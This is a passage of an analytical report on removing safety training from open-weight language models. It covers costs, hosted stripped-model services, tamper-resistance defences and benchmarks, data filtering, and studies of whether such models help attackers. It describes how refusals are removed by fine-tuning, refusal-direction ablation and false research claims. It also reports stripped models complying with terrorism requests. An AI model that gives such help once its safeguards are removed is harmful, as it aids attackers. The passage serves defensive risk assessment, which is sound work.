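At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. One with 27 billion takes 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold. More than half of the models Sokhansanj found were in a format designed for consumer hardware.

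The largest models are too big for home computers. Kimi K2.5 takes up about 595 gigabytes, even though its developer released it at 4 bits per weight, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* reports that running it takes five H200 processors, which together cost about $18 an hour. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four would fall just short. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It would need at least 12 H200s, at about $43 an hour for the same price per processor, not counting the extra memory a model uses while running.

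Running a model of this size quickly becomes more expensive than removing its safeguards. Kimi K2.5 costs $18 an hour to run, so a little over eight hours of use costs as much as repeating the removal study, which is estimated at $150. A hundred hours of help from the model, spread over some weeks, would cost $1,800. That is far more than two cents, but a person can rent the processors by the hour instead of buying them. They also need to know how to set up a model across several processors, which is harder than running a small one on a laptop.

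A given level of ability also requires less hardware over time. Volkov points to three models that all scored about 68% on MMLU. The oldest had 65 billion weights, the next had 8 billion and the newest, released about a year after the first, had 3.8 billion. If that continues, a desktop computer may be able to do in a few years what takes a rack of processors today. Hardware requirements would then mainly limit attackers who need abilities that only the newest and largest models have. Those abilities may matter most for a difficult attack, and MMLU is a poor measure of them.

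### Hosted services

Users can also run a stripped model on someone else's hardware. In July 2026, Hadley called the size of a model like Kimi K3 "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because ordinary users could avoid that barrier if anyone with enough processors offered the stripped model as a service, which was then only a possibility.

By September, a company had launched a commercial service of this kind. SC Media, citing TechCrunch, reported that customers could use open-weight models with their safeguards removed through a web browser or a programming interface. One of the models was GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues had cited as an example of careful staged release. The company says its service is for security testing, and some security firms find such models useful. It offers a moderation layer that customers can set up themselves and says it is working on preventing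 violence, but it had not introduced robust identity checks.

This means the customer needs no hardware and almost no skill. It should also cost less, because a provider can serve many people from the same processors. If 100 customers shared a machine that costs $18 an hour, each would pay 18 cents an hour plus the provider's markup.

Hosting hasn't removed the barrier for every model, though, because a provider has to find it worthwhile to strip and run each one. The September report doesn't establish that anyone sells access to a stripped model with trillions of weights. Such models do seem to be available as files. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, anyone willing to rent the computing power can download a stripped version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. The article mentions this in passing and gives no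 test of how well the stripped version works. Hadley warns that removal at this scale is uncertain and often makes the model worse.

### The risk of being noticed

A person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record of their questions with any company. Hadley considers a stripped frontier model on private hardware close to an ideal technology for terrorists because it is cheap, simple and hard to detect. In the same article, he writes that an individual can't run the largest models at home. His description fits a small stripped model well, but not one with 2.8 trillion weights, which is neither cheap nor simple to run.

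A customer of a hosted service gets a much more capable model than they could run themselves, but their requests pass through a company's servers, and the company can keep records, refuse service or respond to a court order. Whether it does any of this depends on the company and the law where it operates. Hadley worries about providers in permissive countries, and he wants companies that host models to check customers who make large-scale use of models with their safeguards removed.

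Renting processors falls somewhere in between, because the rental company has a record of the customer and the payment but doesn't ordinarily monitor what its customers' programs do. It could still notice a new customer who rents a dozen of the most powerful processors available, which is harder to overlook than someone using a laptop.

Most of the misuse known so far came to light because people talked about it. In one example reported by NPR, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors such groups, saw the message. In another, someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards and got a recommendation for a program that removes them.

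## Training models to resist removal

Developers don't usually design safety training to survive deliberate modification, which is one reason it is so easy to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences to make removal harder. Those added after pretraining have mostly failed in independent tests. Keeping dangerous information out of the training data has worked much better, though only for some subjects, and it doesn't stop anyone from giving the model that information later.

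### Tamper resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is how much deliberate modification a safeguard withstands before it fails. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make removing them more laborious.

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to safeguard removal in gradient steps. A model that starts giving harmful answers after 50 steps of fine-tuning is less resistant than one that does so after 5,000. But steps vary in size, because each can use a single short example or a large batch of long ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used up to 32,768 tokens per step, and their longest test, of about 10,000 steps, covered 305 million tokens. With one 300-token example per step, the same number of steps would cover only 3 million. A step count also leaves out the work of collecting examples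 and the effort spent on failed attempts.

Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't show that a model can resist other attacks. A defence has to withstand the easiest attack available, so a model that withstands 5,000 steps of fine-tuning is still poorly protected if ablation can remove its refusals in ten minutes.

### Defences added after pretraining

The best-known defence is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, by Tamirisa and colleagues. It simulates attacks during training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the current model on harmful answers for several steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how strongly the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the weights from before the attack to reduce that preference.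 If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR tries to minimise

average harmfulness of attack(θ), over many simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training minimises the harmfulness of the model with its current weights, θ. TAR also penalises changes in how the model handles harmless text, to preserve its general ability.

TAR's protection would last only if real attacks resembled the simulated ones. The simulated attacks are short because training has to run one in every round. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, each simulated attack lasted 4 to 16 steps. A real attacker can train for much longer, with different data and settings. Casper and colleagues note that TAR and similar methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against a wider variety might give more general protection.

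A related defence, SEAM, tries to make a model break if an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful answers. It compares the weight changes that would teach the model harmful answers with those that would teach it ordinary ones, and trains the model until the two point in opposite directions. Each step towards harmful answers then also reduces the model's general ability. This only works if the attacker uses fine-tuning and the directions stay opposed as the weights change.

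Other defences disrupt the activations that harmful text produces. Circuit breaking trains low-rank add-ons at several layers to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and to turn those on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. This is meant to scramble the information that later layers need. A variant adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke harmful behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

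O'Brien and colleagues found that the processing scrambled by circuit breaking isn't hard to rebuild. They used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of weapons-related biology, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly stopped working. The articles couldn't have taught the model the suppressed facts, so it must still have had them.

Developers can also train a model to resist ablation. ReFAT, for example, simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it. This protection would last only if no other small set of directions controlled refusal in the trained model. Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions in ordinary models, so protecting one may not be enough. The refusals would also have to survive fine-tuning, which can remove them without targeting any particular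 direction.

### TamperBench

These defences are hard to compare from the papers that introduced them, because each paper used its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. The models had up to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence, using weights that the defences' inventors had published.

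Eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning. Two of these used harmless data, to represent developers who weaken a model by accident, and six used harmful data. The ninth attack altered the model's internal representations while it ran. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or 360 attempts per model. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the attempts that left the model's ability largely intact.

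Hossain and colleagues allowed an attack to lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 0.45, for example, could fall to 0.405. Without this limit, the search would favor attacks that wreck the model. When they removed it, the attack that scored highest for harmfulness on Qwen3-8B cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 18%. The limit is slightly imprecise because they used only 560 questions, which gives a score of 0.45 a standard error of about 0.02.

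All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74 out of a possible 1. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A kind of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques, gave the highest score for 14 models. But the choice of attack made little difference. Averaged over the models, that attack scored 0.84, ordinary fine-tuning 0.82 and low-rank fine-tuning 0.81. So an attacker doesn't need to find the one method that works on a particular model.

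Post-training had no consistent effect on resistance. After an attack, the post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than the base models, while the post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful, apparently because their answers were better.

Among the five defended models, only TAR clearly reduced the worst-case score, by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama. But the TAR model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of the loss, and wrong answers for the rest. A developer could hardly publish a model that had lost more than half its score, and some of the reduction in harmfulness may reflect worse answers. CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking, preserved the model's ability, but its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the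 undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. On the two post-trained models, four defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and the average harmfulness score after an attack was still at least 0.70. In this test, TAR lowered the average harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

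Larger models were no harder to tamper with. The table compares scores under the same type of attack.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, Llama 3 Instruct | 0.83 (8B) | 0.93 (70B) |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.81 (8B) | 0.86 (32B) |
| Jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.89 (8B) | 0.88 (32B) |

An attack using only 64 harmful examples produced the score of 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues call these results preliminary because they tried fewer attacks and settings on the larger models, but more attempts could only have raised the scores.

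### Developers' claims and outside tests

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. Many methods fail within dozens of steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

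Part of this gap may come from comparing steps with examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider. Either way, several hundred steps is very little training. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. A defence's inventors tend to test it against the threat they had in mind, which was sometimes a weak one. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But no version of Booster or TAR kept any model's score below 0.82 against full-strength low-rank fine-tuning.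 So Booster, like the defence that Goel and colleagues tested, is mainly useful to companies that fine-tune models for customers.

Some defences also fail against methods they were not designed to stop. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that well-known techniques that require no fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests against TAR and SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These figures count a request as successful if any of many attempts worked, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often. TAR held up considerably better than SEAM. But both defences leave the model's harmful knowledge in place and try to block one way of reaching it.

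Kuo and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, which adds simulated ablation to the training of an existing defence. It reduced the success of the simpler attacks by 10% to 20%. Even if those are percentage points, an attack that worked on 73% of requests would still work on more than half. Most earlier methods try to preserve refusals or safe behaviour in general. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), published in September, instead proposes a defence meant to stop a released model from learning a particular capability from new data, while leaving it useful for everything else.

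### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a developer can keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all of the text, but for the others the researchers removed documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A small language model, trained on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the word search, about 8% of the pretraining data.

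A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP, the standard test for such knowledge, by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

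The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

The financial barrier is still small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that all four of these fine-tuning runs together take about 17 hours on two H200 processors. At the rental price in the Kimi K2.5 study, that comes to about $120, or $30 per run. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and texts, a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material, cost over $200,000 to create. These figures don't show how far such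 costs would deter an attacker.

Unlike the other defences, filtering a subject out of the training data means that an attacker has to teach the model that subject, which takes text containing the knowledge. Someone who already has that text has less need of the model. With an ordinary model, the attacker only has to stop it from refusing, and 100 examples on other subjects can be enough.

### Where filtering stops

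Filtering works only if the filter finds nearly all the relevant text, in every language, among hundreds of millions of documents, and the model cannot work out the missing facts from what remains. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that language models can be surprisingly good at inferring knowledge from scattered hints. They also note that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

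A weak filter may have almost no effect. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss for hazardous biological knowledge, which roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A model that reads half as much about a subject can still learn it, so this result is consistent with those of O'Brien and colleagues.

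Filtering also requires that the harmful subject be separable from useful ones. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company with closed models could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users access to an unfiltered one. This would not work if the developer published the weights of both, because anyone could then use the unfiltered model.

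Results from specialised biological models are mixed. These models are trained on sequences such as proteins instead of ordinary text, and their developers typically publish the weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to recover capabilities that data filtering was meant to remove, either by fine-tuning the model or by reading them from its activations. The 2026 study of protein models, which had between 35 million and 3 billion weights, found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but no worse at modelling others. The effect was greater in larger models, which is encouraging for future ones, but it was measured before any fine-tuning.

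Filtering training data can't replace safety training, because it removes knowledge but has little effect on a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have trained models on data without toxic or other harmful text, and those models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in only a few documents, to describe a laboratory technique, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to agree to a request.

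#### Information from outside

A model can also use facts it never learned if someone includes them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could therefore get around the filter by giving the model the right documents or connecting it to a search engine.

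Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, because it disrupts how they process such text regardless of its source. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

How much this matters depends on how hard the documents are to find and understand. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can find the information, a person could use it without the model, so the model adds little. That is probably right for a single fact, but less convincing for a long project, in which someone has to know what to look for, judge conflicting sources and combine them. Casper and colleagues observe that experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that a model without background knowledge might have the same disadvantage as an outsider. As of March 2026, they knew of no test of this in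 large models.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering the training data leaves a model ignorant of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the subject harder to learn as well, by adding deliberately false biology to the data. The models learned the real facts slightly more slowly, but the false text had no convincing advantage over filtering alone. It often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them guess.

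Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results with a different approach in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that medical text became less probable. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model's prediction error down to that of a model trained on all the text.

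| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio grew with model size, while an older method applied after pretraining stayed at about 1.3 to 1.5 times filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on how well the models predicted general text, but it had some effect on how well they predicted text about biology, the subject closest to medicine. If the trend continued to models a thousand times larger, suppression could make a considerable difference. However, four small models are weak evidence for that forecast, and the largest had slightly different settings from the rest.

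The absolute amounts are small. Two million tokens is less than a hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and the models with filtering alone caught up after about as much text as a short novel. The two studies measure different things, which probably explains most of the contrast. Prediction error on medical text can fall quickly as a model picks up the vocabulary and style, before it has learned many facts. On medical questions, the suppressed models scored lower than those with ordinary filtering through the end of the longest attack. But by then they resisted the attack no better than models trained with a simpler method, filtering out individual medical words and phrases, so the lasting advantage may be smaller than the factor of 20 suggests.

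### Tests before release

No defence makes it impossible to remove a model's safeguards. A worst-case assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out. Tse and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models should set a lower threshold for concern than providers of closed models, whose other safeguards can reduce some of the risk.

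In the main example, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Before giving the model extra training in biology and cybersecurity, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero while preserving its capabilities.

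Refusals can hide much of a model's ability in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the approximate level of human experts. The altered version remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. In an outside evaluation by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

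In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Extra security training helped only slightly. On simulated networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, every version failed every task unless it got hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. More security training wouldn't fix those, but a model with better general abilities might avoid them.

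OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model fell short of "High" risk, and the company published the weights, partly because similarly capable open-weight models already existed. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models comparable training, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and they didn't try restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

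Comparing a new model only with those already available can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Each release may add only a little to what people can already download, but a long series of releases could still reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common standards, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on a particular test. For example, a defence that withstands one kind of fine-tuning could pass such a test but still fail against ablation.

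## What a human attacker already spends

How much the price of removing safeguards matters to a human attacker depends on what the rest of the attack costs. Past attacks give a rough idea of that cost. Most took little money, and the most ambitious groups were often held back by the lack of things that money couldn't easily buy.

### Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make chemical and biological weapons that could kill thousands of people. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed the effort in *Aum Shinrikyo*. According to NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from such weapons, they interviewed leading members at length, including some on death row.

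NTI calls Aum's biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group had run, and it failed. The cult had plenty of money and a lead biologist, but it lacked practical skill. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Danzig as saying at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". A technician once fell into a fermentation tank and nearly drowned, but he came to no other harm, so the contents can't have been very potent.

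Aum got further with nerve gas but still fell far short of its aims. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. Fox News, reporting on the study, described the cult's efforts as often bumbling and its persistence as the key to its success. But Danzig and colleagues point out that trial and error takes time and adds risk, since each new attempt gives somebody another chance to notice.

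Al Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 cost an estimated $400,000 to $500,000, according to the *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, which Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote as staff of the US commission that investigated the attacks. The hijackers spent the money mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses, and returned about $26,000 in the last few days. At the time, al Qaeda was raising about $30 million a year, so the plot cost less than 2% of one year's income. If one source of funds had dried up, al Qaeda could easily have replaced it, according to a commission staff statement that Reason quoted in *Terror on a Budget*.

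The September 11 attacks took years and a large organisation, but relatively little money. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed proposed the plan to Osama bin Laden in mid-1996. Bin Laden approved it in late 1998 or early 1999, more than two years before the attacks. Mohammed knew he needed people, money and logistical support that only a large organisation could supply. This account relies heavily on interrogations of captured al Qaeda members. The commission could submit questions but had no control over how the interrogators used them.

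Al Qaeda's wealth helped its biological weapons programme much less. When al Qaeda needed a scientist to take over the work, it had to ask an allied group in Southeast Asia to find one, and he spent several months of 2001 on the project. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin write in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that al Qaeda invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has never demonstrated a serious capability to use them.

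### Cheap plots in Europe

Attacks with ordinary weapons cost much less. In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, Oftedal (2015) used court documents and press reports to estimate what 40 cells spent on plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She counted travel, training, weapons, vehicles and rented premises, but not the members' everyday food and lodging.

| Estimated cost of plot | Number of plots |
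|---|---|
| Nothing spent before the plot was disrupted | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100–1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000–10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000–20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Impossible to estimate | 2 |

Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. These figures are somewhat too low as a guide to what an attack costs, because for plots that the authorities stopped early, Oftedal counted only the money the cell had already spent. Many cells also used training camps and propaganda that larger networks abroad had paid for.

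The cheapest plots involved a knife or an axe, cost as little as $3 and caused few casualties. The Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people and wounded 1,800, are a better benchmark for a human rogue, who wants to cause mass harm. They are among the three plots that cost more than $20,000, and Oftedal cites other estimates that put their cost below $50,000. One man budgeted £70,000 (about $128,000) for a radiological attack in Britain, but the authorities stopped him before he could carry it out.

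Most cells could raise this much money without a rich backer. The members' own salaries, welfare payments and savings were the most common source, and about half of the cells financed themselves entirely. ICCT (2017), a counterterrorism research centre, found that most attacks in Europe don't require large sums, and that petty crime had helped pay for up to 40% of plots. A later update, *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal), found that funding patterns had stayed relatively stable, although foreign sponsors were paying for more plots than before.

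Even small sums can be a problem for attackers with little money. Oftedal found explicit references to a cell or its members being short of money in almost a third of her cases. She also cites the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which did less damage than intended partly because the attackers couldn't afford a more powerful bomb.

### Skill, secrecy and accomplices

An attacker who needs money or expertise can get it from an established organisation, but the contact makes the plot easier to discover. In Oftedal's sample, 10 of the 19 self-financed cells (53%) carried out their attack, compared with 4 of the 19 cells with outside support (21%).

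The numbers are small, and the two groups differed in other ways. Self-financed plots tended to be simpler and to involve fewer people, so they might have succeeded more often regardless of how they were funded. But Oftedal thinks they succeeded more often partly because these cells had no financial links to known terrorists, which made them harder to detect.

Large attacks are also harder to keep secret because they need several kinds of skill, which usually means several people. Any of them may talk, lose their nerve or already be under surveillance. Someone who works alone avoids that problem but has to learn every skill themselves, and each failed attempt takes time.

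In principle, a stripped model could make this choice easier. A lone attacker could run it on a private computer and get technical advice without recruiting a human expert, who might refuse to help or report the request to the police. The model might also shorten trial and error by explaining what went wrong.

A chatbot can't do the laboratory work, however, and somebody still has to obtain the materials, find a place to work and avoid attracting attention. Its advice helps only if the attacker can carry it out. Aum had people with scientific training and still failed in its attempts to make biological weapons, which suggests that written advice alone would not have been enough.

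### A stripped model in a hackathon

In 2023, Gopal and colleagues tested whether a model without safeguards would help people plan a biological attack. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B to remove its safeguards and called the result "Spicy". Hackathon participants then pretended to be attackers, made their intentions obvious, and asked both versions how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The original model mostly refused, while Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information.

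Critics objected that the experiment had no control group attempting the same task with only a search engine, so the results couldn't show what the model had added. The researchers themselves wrote that online sources and scientific publications already contained enough information to work out several ways to obtain the virus.

The critics also doubted that a beginner could have used the model as successfully as the results implied. When participants failed to find an important piece of information, the researchers questioned the model themselves to see whether it could produce it. This tests what someone who already knows what to ask can get from the model. Participants also wasted considerable time on facts and citations the model had invented. The researchers said the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Someone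 with no training would struggle to do that. Participants only had to produce a plan, and nobody checked whether they could carry it out.

One of the researchers replied that the paper was meant to warn about future models, not to prove that Llama 2 was more useful than a search engine. The researcher agreed that a controlled study would help, but also argued that a model could lead more people to attempt a biological attack by persuading them that it was feasible. A comparison with a search engine might not detect that effect, but the hackathon didn't measure it either. The hackathon mainly showed that fine-tuning turned refusals into answers, which other experiments had already established.

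### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous requests and answers.

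The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using materials chosen for research. They were given no instructions and had to work out which methods and materials to use from a description of the goal and an inventory that included irrelevant items.

The main test was whether a participant could complete the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people worse at the tasks, and too few people in either group succeeded to show that the models were useless.

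Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

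Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the true effect could be anywhere from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing that few participants had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

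Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong answers in a task that required detailed DNA analysis, although they could explain routine procedures. The participants may also have used the models badly, since two fifths of the language-model group never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner how to hold and move things.

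The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The participants got a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, didn't have to hide anything, and did the tasks separately without having to join them into one project. But a committed attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better and study outside working hours, which the trial didn't allow.

The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that the leading models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence about current models. It measured how much a language model helps people who already have the internet. It didn't compare a stripped model with its original, so it didn't measure how much removing refusals helps.

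### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

In July 2026, Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, published a pilot test of how language models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Each request came in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be doing research.

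Two of the 27 models were stripped versions that other people had published. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. The sample is small, with only two models and roughly 90 responses per model, but the result is what we would expect from the experiments on refusal removal.

The other models did not refuse reliably. Over the whole pilot, the models fully refused 57% of requests. For another 15%, they warned the user about the danger but supplied the content anyway. Claiming to do research instead of stating a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%. An attacker can therefore get a good deal of help from a model with its safeguards in place by lying about the reason for a request. Removing the safeguards adds help with the requests that the model would still have refused.

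How often the models refused depended on the subject. They refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two thirds of those about avoiding detection and about planning or running operations with AI agents. Removing the safeguards would therefore make the biggest difference to requests about weapons, where a lack of practical skill or materials is also most likely to hold an attacker back after the model has answered.

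In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to answer critics' objection to the 2023 hackathon. An automated system ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, and compared it with the model's answer. By Tech Against Terrorism's count, about a third of all responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information.

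This is better than no comparison, but the result depends on how well the automated system searched. If it missed something that a patient person would have found, the model would get credit for it. One answer above the threshold is also a low bar for counting a model among the 15. The pilot graded text, while the laboratory trial measured what people could do with it. Hadley considers the pilot's figures a lower bound because the testers asked each question once, with no follow-ups or jailbreaks. That is a fair point about the models' willingness to help, but more willingness doesn't necessarily make their answers more useful.

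### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard and colleagues, who study security at Coventry University, expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. A language model can write propaganda faster and sift through information about a target, but terrorists could already do both. The researchers think an attacker would still need a great deal of skill and knowledge for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

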